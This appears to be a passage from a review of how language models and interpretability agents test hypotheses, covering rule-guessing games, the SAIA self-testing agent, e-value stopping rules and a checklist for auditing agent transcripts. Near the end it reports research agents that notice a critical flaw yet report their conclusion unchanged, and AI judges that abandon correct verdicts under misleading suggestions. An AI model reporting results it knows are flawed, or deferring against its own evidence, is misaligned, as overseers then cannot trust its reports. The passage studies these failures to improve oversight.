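In one published game, the rule was "body part" and GPT-5.2-Chat began with a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (the organ fish use to sense movement in water) and a third eye. It guessed that the rule was specialised sense organs and tested three more, including the electricity-sensing organs of sharks, all of which fitted. These positive tests could not show whether the hypothesis was too narrow, because every sense organ is a body part.

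In its second test, the model combined a retina and a cochlea with a neuron, which isn't a sense organ, and learned that the three did not all fit, which agreed with its hypothesis. That answer is debatable, because many people would call a neuron a part of the body. After one more test, the model wrongly guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors".

The model then used a turn to check whether the rule excluded the familiar senses, although a taste bud had already fitted in the third test. On turn 6 it tried a heart, a kidney and a lung, which were hard negatives because they are organs but not sense organs. All three fitted, and the model guessed "anatomical body parts" on turn 7. It could have tried these organs on turn 2.

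### Positive tests and success

GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games. Among instruction-tuned models, which don't reason at length before answering, the best found it in 41%. Success also depended heavily on the rule. GPT-5.2-Chat won every game about animals, but most models won between 0% and 30% of the games about artifacts, a category that includes guitars, blankets and warships.

Bertolazzi and colleagues use "confirmation bias" to mean the share of a model's tests that are positive. To classify each test, a language model reads the player's hypothesis and reasoning and judges whether the player expected all three items to fit. "Share of positive tests" is a safer name, because preferring positive tests can be sensible. This share was 81.8% for Llama-4-Maverick, and across the twelve models it had a rank correlation of −0.779 with success.

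The pattern also appears among games played by the same model. GPT-5.2-Chat's share of positive tests was 20% in the games it won and 50% in the games it lost. For GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, the shares were 17% and 53%. Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret, because stronger models might both run more negative tests and know more about categories.

To separate the choice of tests from errors in the feedback, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to all 1,200 games:

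log(odds of success) = 1.955 − 4.148 × (share of positive tests) − 0.123 × (feedback error) + (adjustment for the model)

The feedback term is 1 if a human check found an error in the game and 0 otherwise. The odds ratio for positive tests is e^−4.148, or 0.016, so the odds of winning with only positive tests were about one sixty-third of the odds with only negative tests. Because that compares two extremes, the table gives the more useful probabilities in between, calculated from the equation for an average model with no feedback error.

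| Share of positive tests | Estimated chance of finding the rule |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 25% | 71% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 75% | 24% |
| 100% | 10% |

Each additional 10 percentage points of positive tests cuts the odds of success by about a third.

Feedback errors had an odds ratio of 0.885 (95% interval about 0.66 to 1.18), an effect the researchers call negligible. The true effect could be larger, because people checked only one test and one guess per game. If 3% of the answers were wrong, about a quarter of games with ten tests would contain at least one error, and most of those games would still count as free of errors. That would push the estimated effect towards zero. A single wrong answer might do a lot of damage, as the one about the neuron may have done.

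The regression also can't show that positive tests caused the failures. Because of how the opening items are chosen, a model's first hypothesis is usually too narrow for any positive test to refute, so a model that wins has nearly always run a negative test or learned from a wrong guess. The design therefore partly produces the strong link between negative tests and success. Jhaveri and colleagues have better evidence about cause because they changed the instructions and measured the result.

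### Trying to refute a hypothesis and succeeding

Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5-Mini label every test turn with one of the five relations between the hypothesis and the rule. For almost all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of these turns. GPT-5.2-Chat was the exception, as its hypotheses were too narrow less often and partly overlapped the rule more often.

From this record, the researchers calculated how often a test refuted the hypothesis. GPT-OSS-20B did best, at 59.2% of tests, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 53.4% and GPT-5.2-Chat at 49.5%. Llama-4-Maverick came last at 18.0%. GPT-5-Nano reached only 26.6% although it is a reasoning model.

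Models that ran more negative tests refuted more hypotheses (the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the rate of refutation was −0.937), but many negative tests refuted nothing. GPT-5.2-Chat's figures for won and lost games imply that roughly 72% of its tests were negative, while 49.5% of its tests refuted a hypothesis. One reason, as with the dog neuron, is that an item outside H may not fit R either, in which case the test does not refute H.

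The game adds a second reason, because it gives one answer for the whole set of items, so a single item outside the rule can hide what the others would have shown. Suppose the model's hypothesis is "mammals", the rule is "animals", and the model tests a trout, a beetle and a fern. The trout or the beetle alone would have refuted the hypothesis. But the fern isn't an animal, so the model is told that the three don't all fit, which is the same answer it would get if the rule were "mammals".

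If each item outside H has an independent 50% chance of fitting the rule, testing three such items together refutes H only 12.5% of the time, because all three must fit. Testing one such item with two that are known to fit would refute H 50% of the time. An agent studying a neuron avoids this problem because it gets a separate activation for every image.

### Near misses and spelling rules

In a second published game, GPT-5.2-Chat failed although nine of its 14 tests were negative. The rule was "artifact" and the opening items were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model first tried capacitors and resistors, which refuted its idea about coils, and then a gear, a spring and a pulley, which refuted "electrical components". On turn 5 it guessed "tangible physical objects", which was too broad.

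The model then considered words with two syllables, engineering terms, parts of larger machines and words containing the letter "o". To test the last idea, it tried "chair", "car" and "computer". All three fitted the rule, which refuted the idea, since neither "chair" nor "car" contains an "o". The model guessed it anyway, on the false grounds that all three words contain the letter.

By turn 15, "man-made objects" matched every answer the model had received. The model instead guessed "non-living things" and later "countable nouns", which its own test of a cat, a dog and a bird had already ruled out. More negative tests wouldn't have helped much, because the model misread some of the evidence it already had and never proposed "man-made objects".

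Hypotheses that only partly overlapped the rule, such as "contains the letter o", were more common in failed games than in won games for nearly every model. They made up almost 40% of test turns in GPT-5.2-Chat's failed games, 27 percentage points more than in its won games. The gap was 22 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 21 for GLM-5. Positive and negative tests can both refute such a hypothesis, so choosing the right test is less of a difficulty than finding a better hypothesis afterwards.

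Bertolazzi and colleagues also used a list of keyword patterns to find hypotheses about surface features of words, such as their letters or syllables. At least one such hypothesis appeared in 23 of GPT-5.2-Chat's 25 failed games (92%) and in 97.6% of GLM-5's. These hypotheses were significantly more common in failed games than in successful ones for those two models and GPT-OSS-120B, but not for weaker models such as GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B.

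The spelling hypotheses probably did not cause these failures. GPT-5.2-Chat took 5.6 turns on average to win, while a failed game runs to turn 20, which gives the model far more chances to propose an odd idea. If every test had a 10% chance of coming with a spelling hypothesis, at least one would appear in 34% of games with four tests and 77% of games with 14. In the artifact game, the first one appeared on turn 6, just after the wrong guess, so it seems more like a sign that the model had run out of better ideas.

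### Guessing too soon, or not at all

In these games, a wrong guess is the closest thing to premature stopping. For example, GPT-5.2-Chat made its guess about sensory organs after testing only one item that wasn't a sense organ and no other part of the body.

Llama-4-Maverick guessed most often, 6.9 times per game. In games it lost, it averaged 8.5 guesses, so it spent more than two fifths of its turns on wrong guesses. In games it won, it made almost three wrong guesses before the right one. GPT-5.2-Chat and the two GPT-OSS models made between four and five guesses in a typical failed game and fewer than two in a successful one. All the models guessed more in the games they lost, but longer games allow more guesses, which is also a problem for the spelling comparison.

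A wrong early guess may also be an experiment rather than a mistake. When H is too narrow, submitting it is certain to expose the error, whereas a negative test may miss it, and both take one turn. However, "incorrect" doesn't tell the model whether to broaden or narrow its hypothesis. An interpretability agent gets no such feedback when it submits a label.

Some models instead guessed too rarely. Kimi-K2.5 averaged 0.89 guesses per game, so it must have finished at least 11 of its 100 games without guessing. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that stronger models sometimes effectively reached the right rule but abandoned it or ran out of turns before submitting it.

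Hugging Face built a benchmark that penalizes both guessing too soon and waiting too long. It is based on Eleusis, a card game in which players discover a secret rule by seeing which cards it allows. A model loses two points for each wrong guess and one for each turn of delay. It states its current rule and its confidence on every turn, so the researchers can see when it already had the right answer. Most models tended to guess too soon. GPT 5.2 Pro made only 0.13 wrong guesses per round, but it waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the rule.

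Under this scoring, a model should guess when its chance p of being right is above two thirds, since that is when p − 2(1 − p) > 0. When models reported 80% confidence, their rule was often right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, a guess loses 1.4 points on average. Most models still often guessed at 80% confidence, though rarely below it, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash (with low reasoning effort) almost never guessed below 90%. This caution partly made up for the models' overconfidence. The benchmark measured when models guessed, not whether they chose cards that could refute their rule, so it is evidence about stopping but not about confirmation bias.

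### From word categories to network components

Labels in interpretability can be too narrow. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that a language model shown only the texts that most strongly activate a feature often writes a specific label that fits those texts but misses much of what else the feature responds to. Much like a player who sees three sense organs, an agent that starts from such texts needs negative tests.

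When Paulo and colleagues drew the texts from the whole range of activations, the labels could come out too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, say that automatic labels generally tend to be too broad. FALSIFYBENCH has few overly broad hypotheses, and the advantage of negative tests in that benchmark doesn't extend to them.

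*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples. An existing label described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to match the label didn't activate it at all. The feature responds to material about the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases, a positive test was enough to refute the label.

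Some ways of scoring labels fail to detect this error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a component that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" earned a high score because the score depended mostly on whether the label covered the texts that activate the component, and "stop" covers them all. An agent that tested only "don't stop" and "can't stop" would also miss the error. To find it, the agent would have to test a sentence such as "the bus will stop here", which is a positive test of "stop".

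Hypotheses about spelling did not help in the word games, but they can be correct for a network. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows two features of Gemma-2-9B that both respond to tokens beginning with "sta". Its system for diagnosing bad labels has a category for explanations that miss such surface patterns. Training an agent to avoid hypotheses about spelling, based on FALSIFYBENCH, could therefore make it worse at labelling features.

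A component's response also varies by degree, even though a word either fits a category or doesn't. When the FIND function for road transport returned 0.13 for "train", the agent had to decide whether that was a weak match or no match. Partly for this reason, Kim and colleagues give their labelling model examples from four levels of activation, to capture more than the strongest responses.

Every game also has an answer that fits in a word or two, but some features do not. Kim and colleagues describe features that respond to a mixture of texts with no coherent pattern, and others that seem to follow a concept but have arbitrary exceptions, where a different feature responds instead. If a dog feature doesn't respond to beagles because another feature does, beagles are a valid counterexample to the label "dogs". But no neater category fits, and the most accurate label may be "dogs, except beagles".

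## Stopping rules and independent checks

Most of the agents described so far, including MAIA, decided for themselves when they had enough evidence. Some newer systems take part of that decision away from the agent. For example, the agent's conclusion may have to pass a test on new data, or the program that runs the agent may end the search after a fixed number of failures.

### An agent that tests its own conclusion

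*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) adapts MAIA into an agent called SAIA, which studies a whole image classifier instead of a single neuron. SAIA has to find visual attributes that the classifier's scores depend on. For example, a vase classifier might score vases higher when they hold flowers.

The researchers planted dependencies in 130 classifiers, each made from two existing networks. One network detects the object and the other checks for an attribute. For example, a bird classifier that depends on a beach background gives a bird on a beach the full score and a bird anywhere else a reduced one. Other classifiers depend on an object's colour or material, or on the age or gender of the person with it. Some of these reverse a stereotype, such as a tie detector that gives higher scores to ties worn by women.

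SAIA runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and begins much as MAIA does, by generating and editing images until it reaches a conclusion. A second language model uses the conclusion to write prompts for 20 new images, ten meant to show the object with the attribute and ten without it. An image generator produces the images, and the classifier scores them. If the conclusion is right, the ten images meant to have the attribute should score clearly higher.

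When the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA gets the 20 images with their scores and the ten real photographs that the classifier scored highest, then writes a new list of hypotheses to test. In one run, it had concluded that a teddy bear classifier gave higher scores to images with educational settings. The highest scores in the test came from images of children interacting with the bear, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. Most runs ended after two to four rounds. After ten rounds, SAIA reports whichever conclusion fitted the classifier's scores best.

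The instructions for this second look attribute the hypothesis to "a fellow scientist". Cowley and Byrne found that people readily falsified a hypothesis they believed was somebody else's, so the wording may help. Li and colleagues do not report comparing these instructions with a version that omits the wording.

### How much the extra test helped

The researchers scored each conclusion by generating another 20 images and counting how often it correctly predicted whether the classifier's score would be high or low. SAIA's accuracy rose over the rounds for both strong and weak dependencies, and ended higher than that of a MAIA-like agent with the same tools and language model but no self-test.

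SAIA also outperformed the best of ten separate runs of the MAIA-style agent, so repeated attempts alone didn't produce the same gain. This comparison matters because SAIA runs more experiments than a single MAIA-style run, and pooling parallel runs had helped Anthropic's auditing agent.

However, the score comes from almost the same test that SAIA has to pass before it can stop, and an agent that revises its answer until it passes should do well on a near copy. In a more independent check, GPT-4 compared two agents' descriptions with the planted one and chose the closer match. Several of the published preference rates for SAIA are near 60%, where 50% would be a tie.

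Ten more classifiers, each with two planted attributes, show more clearly what the self-test can detect. Five gave a full score only when both attributes were present, and the other five did so when either was present. The table gives the number of classifiers for which each agent found both attributes, one, or neither.

| Classifier needs | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
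| Both attributes | SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both attributes | Same agent without self-test | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Either attribute | Same agent without self-test | 0 | 2 | 3 |

There are only five classifiers of each kind, but the difference is what we would expect from the earlier table of relations between H and R. Suppose a detector responds only to wooden benches on a beach, and SAIA concludes that it responds to wooden benches in general. This hypothesis is too broad. The self-test will include wooden benches in parks and gardens, and most of them will score low, so SAIA will resume its investigation.

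If the detector responds to benches that are either wooden or on a beach, the hypothesis "wooden benches" is too narrow. Every wooden bench scores high, so only a negative test, such as a metal bench on a beach, can expose the error. Ten negative images may include no such bench, much as a small sample of countries can miss an exception in FIND. Even if one does appear, it may not lead the agent to resume testing. Suppose benches score 1 if they meet either condition and 0.1 otherwise. One metal bench on a beach raises the average of the ten negative images from 0.1 to 0.19, still far below the wooden benches' average of 1.

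A rule that reopened the inquiry after any single high-scoring negative image would catch this case, but faulty images would also trigger it more often. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA does badly on these classifiers because it stops once it has found one attribute. That could explain only one of its four failures, because it found neither attribute in the other three.

### Faulty images and reversed stereotypes

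When the researchers replaced half of the image generator's prompts with blank ones, SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. This kind of fault is easy to detect because the images have nothing to do with the request.

SAIA was also slowed by a subtler fault, an image generator that drew mostly men. The researchers gave it a tie detector that depends on the wearer being a man and changed "a person" in SAIA's image prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the dependency every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men, because nearly every tie then scored high and there was little contrast to learn from. SAIA sometimes got around such faults by editing a real photograph instead of generating one.

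SAIA did worse on the classifiers with reversed stereotypes, although it still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think confirmation bias is a likely reason, because the underlying language model associates ties with men. But they also observed that the image generator almost always produced a man when asked for a person wearing a tie, so SAIA may have lacked the images it needed. Giving SAIA a balanced set of real photographs would help separate the two explanations.

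The researchers also used real photographs to check SAIA's conclusions about two widely used networks. SAIA had concluded that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The average score was 0.49 for real photographs with a crosswalk and 0.07 for those without one. The evidence for SAIA's conclusion about wine glasses in CLIP was much weaker, as the average scores differed by 0.06 on generated images and 0.01 on real ones.

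### Why activating the neuron is not enough

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, also test labels on newly generated images, but only ones that show the labelled concept. Their system takes the 20 images that most activate a neuron, groups similar ones and gives each group labels from a fixed list. A neuron that responds to dogs and clocks can therefore get a label for each if both appear among the 20 images.

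The system then generates images for every label and calculates each label's activation rate, which is the share of its generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original photographs do. It drops labels with a below-average rate.

This test can show that a label is wrong. The top images for one neuron suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the generated images of beards activated the neuron strongly, compared with 98% of those of curly coats. A human or an agent looking at the top images alone might have kept both labels.

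But a label that is too narrow will pass, because every generated image is a positive test. If a neuron responds to all mammals, "dogs" and even "Labradors" would pass.

The filter could even select for the narrower label. Suppose 98% of generated dogs activate the neuron strongly, but only 70% of generated mammals do, because some are whales and bats, which activate it more weakly. In Ji and colleagues' main experiment, labels had an average rate of about 73% before filtering. A filter with that threshold would keep "dogs" and discard "mammals".

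Part of the filter's improvement in the mean activation rate, from 73% to 86%, is also automatic, because removing the below-average members of any group raises the group's average. The network's final layer offers a fairer comparison, because each neuron there stands for a known class. In that layer, the filter raised two measures of how closely the labels matched the class names, from 0.766 to 0.791 and from 0.419 to 0.455. CLIP-Dissect, an older method, scored 0.787 and 0.446 with the same list of words and no such filter.

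### Rival hypotheses and hard negatives

An agent needs hard negatives to expose a label that is too narrow, and it can find them more easily if it first writes down several explanations. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes a system in which one agent proposes competing hypotheses about a feature in a language model and tests them with targeted control prompts. The system's explanations were reportedly better than those written in a single pass.

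The component that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" shows how such controls can work. It might respond to the word "stop", to "stop" after a negation, or to any verb after a negation. Two short prompts can distinguish these three explanations.

| Explanation | "The bus will stop" | "Don't go" |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | Fires | Silent |
| "Stop" after a negation | Silent | Silent |
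| Any verb after a negation | Silent | Fires |

Each prompt is a hard negative for the middle explanation because it shares one of that explanation's two parts. Jhaveri and colleagues' number games also suggest that models test differently when they have the alternatives available, and Dual-Goal and Think-in-Opposites may work partly by leading models to generate some.

Writing down rival explanations doesn't rule out the ones the agent never considers. For example, the component might respond only to contractions, in which case "do not stop" would not activate it. Neither prompt in the table tests this, so an agent could eliminate two of its three explanations and still report the wrong one.

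### Multiplying evidence until it reaches 20

POPPER (Huang et al., 2025) uses a statistical rule to decide when to stop. Its agents test a hypothesis through its consequences. The null hypothesis for each test is that the predicted effect is absent, and POPPER converts the test's result into an e-value. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence that the effect is real.

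The e-values from successive tests are multiplied. Testing stops and the hypothesis is accepted when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable risk of a false positive. For a risk of 5%, the product must reach 1/0.05 = 20.

With an ordinary significance test, deciding when to stop based on the results raises the false positive rate. If an agent runs up to five independent tests and stops as soon as one is significant at the 5% level, its chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. E-values avoid this problem. When there is no real effect, the agent's accumulated e-value behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only fair games. The gambler's chance of ever holding 20 coins is at most one in 20, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop.

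Suppose an agent wants to show that a neuron prefers dogs to teapots. In each test, it shows the neuron a new photograph of a dog and a new photograph of a teapot and checks which activates it more. Under the null hypothesis, each wins half the time. The agent bets that the dog will win 90% of the time, so the e-value is

0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 if the dog wins, and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 if the teapot wins.

Under the null hypothesis, the two factors average (1.8 + 0.2) / 2 = 1, as required. After five wins for the dog, the product is 1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9, which isn't quite enough. A sixth win takes it to 34, and the agent can stop. If the teapot wins one of the tests, the agent needs eight wins for the dog instead of six, since 0.2 × 1.8⁸ ≈ 22.

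The guarantee holds only if the agent fixes each bet before it sees the result and includes the tests that went badly. The agent may use earlier results to choose the next test, but the next e-value must still average at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given those results. Showing the same two photographs six times would break this condition because the result would be the same every time, and the agent would reach 34 with the evidence of a single comparison.

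The null hypothesis must also be true whenever the agent's hypothesis is false, and an interpretability agent could easily get this wrong. If the neuron responds to all mammals, "dogs" is the wrong label, but the neuron still responds more strongly to dogs than to teapots. The product will soon pass 20, and the statistics will be correct about that difference, but the agent would be wrong to conclude that the neuron responds specifically to dogs.

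Comparing dogs with cats would make the test useful. If the neuron responds equally to both, each will produce the stronger response about half the time, and the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This changes only the comparison, which the stopping rule does not determine, and leaves the threshold and formula the same.

A product that stays low doesn't prove the null hypothesis. The agent may have placed poor bets or run too few tests, so it still needs a limit on testing and a way to report that the question remains open.

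### Refuting more candidates before stopping

A simpler rule requires the agent to rule out a certain share of the possible answers. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, tried this with case descriptions from traditional Chinese medicine. For each case, a model had to choose one or more of ten options. It compared every option with every piece of evidence and could answer only after rejecting at least half of the options. If it had rejected fewer, it had to examine the evidence again.

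The researchers also tried thresholds of a quarter and three quarters on 200 cases, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The scores measure overlap with the experts' answers.

| Share of options the model must reject | Identifying the syndrome | Identifying how the illness developed |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.368 | 0.333 |
| One half | 0.380 | 0.323 |
| Three quarters | 0.403 | 0.361 |

Raising the threshold from one half to three quarters gave a significant improvement on the second task (p = 0.036) but not on the first. The evidence is modest because there was one run per threshold and the researchers made four such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. On the second task, the loosest threshold also did slightly better than the middle one.

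The stricter threshold may have raised the score just by shortening the model's answers, rather than by improving its testing. With ten options, a model that has to reject three quarters can keep at most two, while one that has to reject half can keep five. The score penalises extra answers, and in about 30% of cases the model had chosen more syndromes than the experts did.

The model also decides for itself whether an option counts as rejected, so it can meet the threshold without finding a real contradiction. Even with the strictest threshold, it scored well below its results when it simply answered the question (0.481 and 0.455). The full procedure helped mainly with models that often failed to produce a usable answer.

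An interpretability agent usually has no fixed list of candidate explanations, so it could satisfy a similar rule by inventing three absurd ones and rejecting them. A threshold would make more sense for a task like SAEScientist-Bench, where the agent chooses among existing features and rejects each one based on measured activations.

### Finding a flaw and reporting anyway

A self-test can improve a conclusion only if the agent changes something after a bad result. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, found that research agents often don't. They tested eight combinations of models and supporting software on 100 research tasks based on published science, from planning to a written report. Each run ended with the agent reviewing its own work.

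In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical flaw during this review and then reported its conclusion unchanged. In one run, an agent forecasting buildings' energy needs found that its baseline was broken. A one-line fix would have repaired it, but the agent left it as it was and opened its abstract with a claim that depended on the broken baseline.

An AI judge assigned these labels. It agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues trust this group of labels less than the others. Still, the rate is high enough that moderate labelling errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

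Quitting early seems to have been less common. The researchers list 45 kinds of failure and group early quitting with two others, polishing minor details and sticking to a failed approach. Based on the published percentages, these three together account for about 390 findings, so early quitting occurred in at most about half of the runs and probably in far fewer. In 44.6% of runs, the agent set a condition for disproving its hypothesis that could not be met, so more testing could not disprove the hypothesis by that standard.

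Fei and colleagues suggest that the software could refuse a report until the agent has fixed the flaw or changed the claim. SAIA does something similar, reopening the inquiry when a self-test fails. Fei and colleagues did not try their proposal on research agents, and they point out that it wouldn't help an agent that never considers a second hypothesis, because its log would contain nothing to flag.

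### Searching on after the evidence has run out

Agents can also continue for too long. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool and questions that required two linked facts. In some runs, the researchers replaced the search results with irrelevant paragraphs. When asked, the agents judged 97–100% of these results useless.

After five useless results in a row, the agents mostly kept searching, and five of the seven answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one without being made to. When the researchers made it answer, it got 114 right, presumably because it could often work out the answer from memory and the little it had found.

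Instructions in the prompt only partly changed this behaviour. Some models sometimes followed a written rule to stop after five useless results, while others answered early regardless of what they had found. Telling the smaller models how many actions they had left made them wait until the last one to answer. When the researchers raised the limit from eight actions to 16, those models made about twice as many searches but did no better.

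The most reliable remedy was to enforce the stopping rule in the program that runs the agent. After five consecutive results that the agent had judged useless, the program allowed no action except answering. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50% to 60%, averaged over settings in which the search tool worked, failed or recovered. Four open models gained between about 3 and 7 percentage points. For one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, announcing the budget raised success more than the enforced rule did, but also made the model search until the deadline.

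A useless search result is different from a counterexample, and an interpretability agent that stopped after five uninformative tests might stop too soon. The rule would work better if it forced a change of approach. For instance, if five tests in a row give the result that every remaining hypothesis predicted, the program could require a new hypothesis or a test for which the existing ones predict different results.

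### When the checker is biased too

A second agent could check the first one's work, but it may have its own bias. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied language models that judge whether another agent has completed a task. The judges could run code, search databases and inspect files, but they still tended to shift towards a verdict suggested to them. Misleading suggestions overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge otherwise got right.

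More investigation did not reliably protect the judges. In most of the harmful cases involving the two Claude judges, the judge gathered the right evidence, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the suggestion. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and they made the judges ignore some correct suggestions.

An interpretability agent's report is usually confident, and it may influence whoever checks it. A checker that reads "the neuron responds to dogs, as confirmed by ten experiments" may be less critical than one that receives only the images and activations, which is why MAIA uses a separate image describer. The decision to reopen SAIA's inquiry depends on the classifier's scores, which the wording of a report cannot change. But the model that writes the test prompts is given the conclusion, and it could still choose negative images that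 are too easy.

### A checklist for reading a transcript

1. Think of a plausible rival to the agent's answer and look for a test on which the two predicted different results. Six wins for dogs over teapots take the evidence past 20 without counting against "mammals".
2. Read the negative tests one at a time. A single metal bench on a beach would barely change the average in SAIA's self-test, although it would refute the label "wooden benches".
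3. Look at the images or texts that the tools produced, not just the agent's requests. SAIA needed more rounds when its generator kept drawing men.
4. When the agent claims to have ruled out a rival, find the measurement that did so. In Liu and colleagues' procedure, the model decided for itself which options it had rejected.
5. Search the log for doubts that are missing from the report. Fei and colleagues found an unrepaired flaw of this kind in 82.5% of runs.
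6. Find out why the run ended. An answer on the last permitted action may be a response to the deadline, as it was for the smaller models that Zhang and colleagues told about their budget.
7. Check whether the final score repeats the test that the answer had to pass. The activation rate that Ji and colleagues report does, so part of its rise was guaranteed.
8. If another model approved the answer, find out what it knew beforehand. The judges that Brown and colleagues studied often abandoned a correct verdict for a suggested one.
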